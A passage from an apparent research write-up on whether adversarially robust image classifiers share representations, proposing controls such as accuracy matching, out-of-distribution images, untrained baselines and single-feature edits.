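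| Match standard networks to robust ones in accuracy or dimension | robust pairs still score higher | the gap shrinks or disappears |
| Use pictures from outside the training distribution | robust pairs stay similar | similarity falls, because it came from grouping pictures by class |
| Change one feature at a time | both networks respond alike | the networks respond differently |

Untrained networks provide a baseline for the similarity between standard trained networks. In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) took the principal components of a network's activations and tested how well a linear regression could predict each one from other networks. In 20 trained ResNet-18s, most components were specific to one network, and a small group appeared in all of them. Some components also appeared in all of 20 untrained ResNet-18s, and these shared components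 can only come from the architecture and the statistics of the images.

Chen and Bonner found that the components shared by trained networks were much easier to predict from human brain activity than those shared by untrained networks. Fewer than ten of the trained networks' shared components were enough to preserve most of a network's measured similarity to the brain, so a high similarity score can depend on very few dimensions. They grouped their networks by random initialization, architecture and task, and did not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Adding a group of robust networks would show whether more of their components are shared, or whether the same few components account for more of the variance.

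Chen and Bonner also found shared components among nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks, such as classifying objects, identifying rotations and solving jigsaw puzzles. The similarity between robust networks trained on different tasks would have to exceed this baseline. Nanda and colleagues found that adversarial training raised STIR between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, but those datasets contain similar photographs. Comparing a network trained on house numbers with one trained on animals would be a harder test. High similarity between them would rule out task-specific features as the cause, though general features such as edges and colours could still produce it.

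Matching accuracy matters because robust networks usually make more mistakes than standard ones. Researchers could make standard networks no more accurate than robust ones by stopping their training early or using less data. They could match dimension by dropping the weakest principal components of a standard representation until its participation ratio equals that of a robust one. If standard pairs then scored as high as robust pairs, the original gap would be weak evidence of shared robust features.

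Comparing networks on images from outside the training distribution reduces the influence of class labels. Engstrom and colleagues reconstructed such images from the representations of robust networks, but did not compare two networks on them. A test could compare two robust CIFAR-10 networks on images of textures or buildings, which belong to none of the ten classes. Similar representations would be harder to attribute to the labels, although both networks might still sort the images into the same CIFAR-10 classes. The test should also include untrained networks as a baseline, since any network may produce similar representations for textures with similar pixels.

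Changing one feature at a time would provide the most direct evidence. Karl Li's experiments did this, but they compared sparse autoencoders trained on the same model. For separate robust networks, researchers could use the method of Engstrom and colleagues to alter many different pictures so that one coordinate in network A rises, then record which directions in network B respond. If the changes add cat ears, but the direction in B that matched the coordinate on ordinary photographs does not respond, that direction detects something else that cats have.
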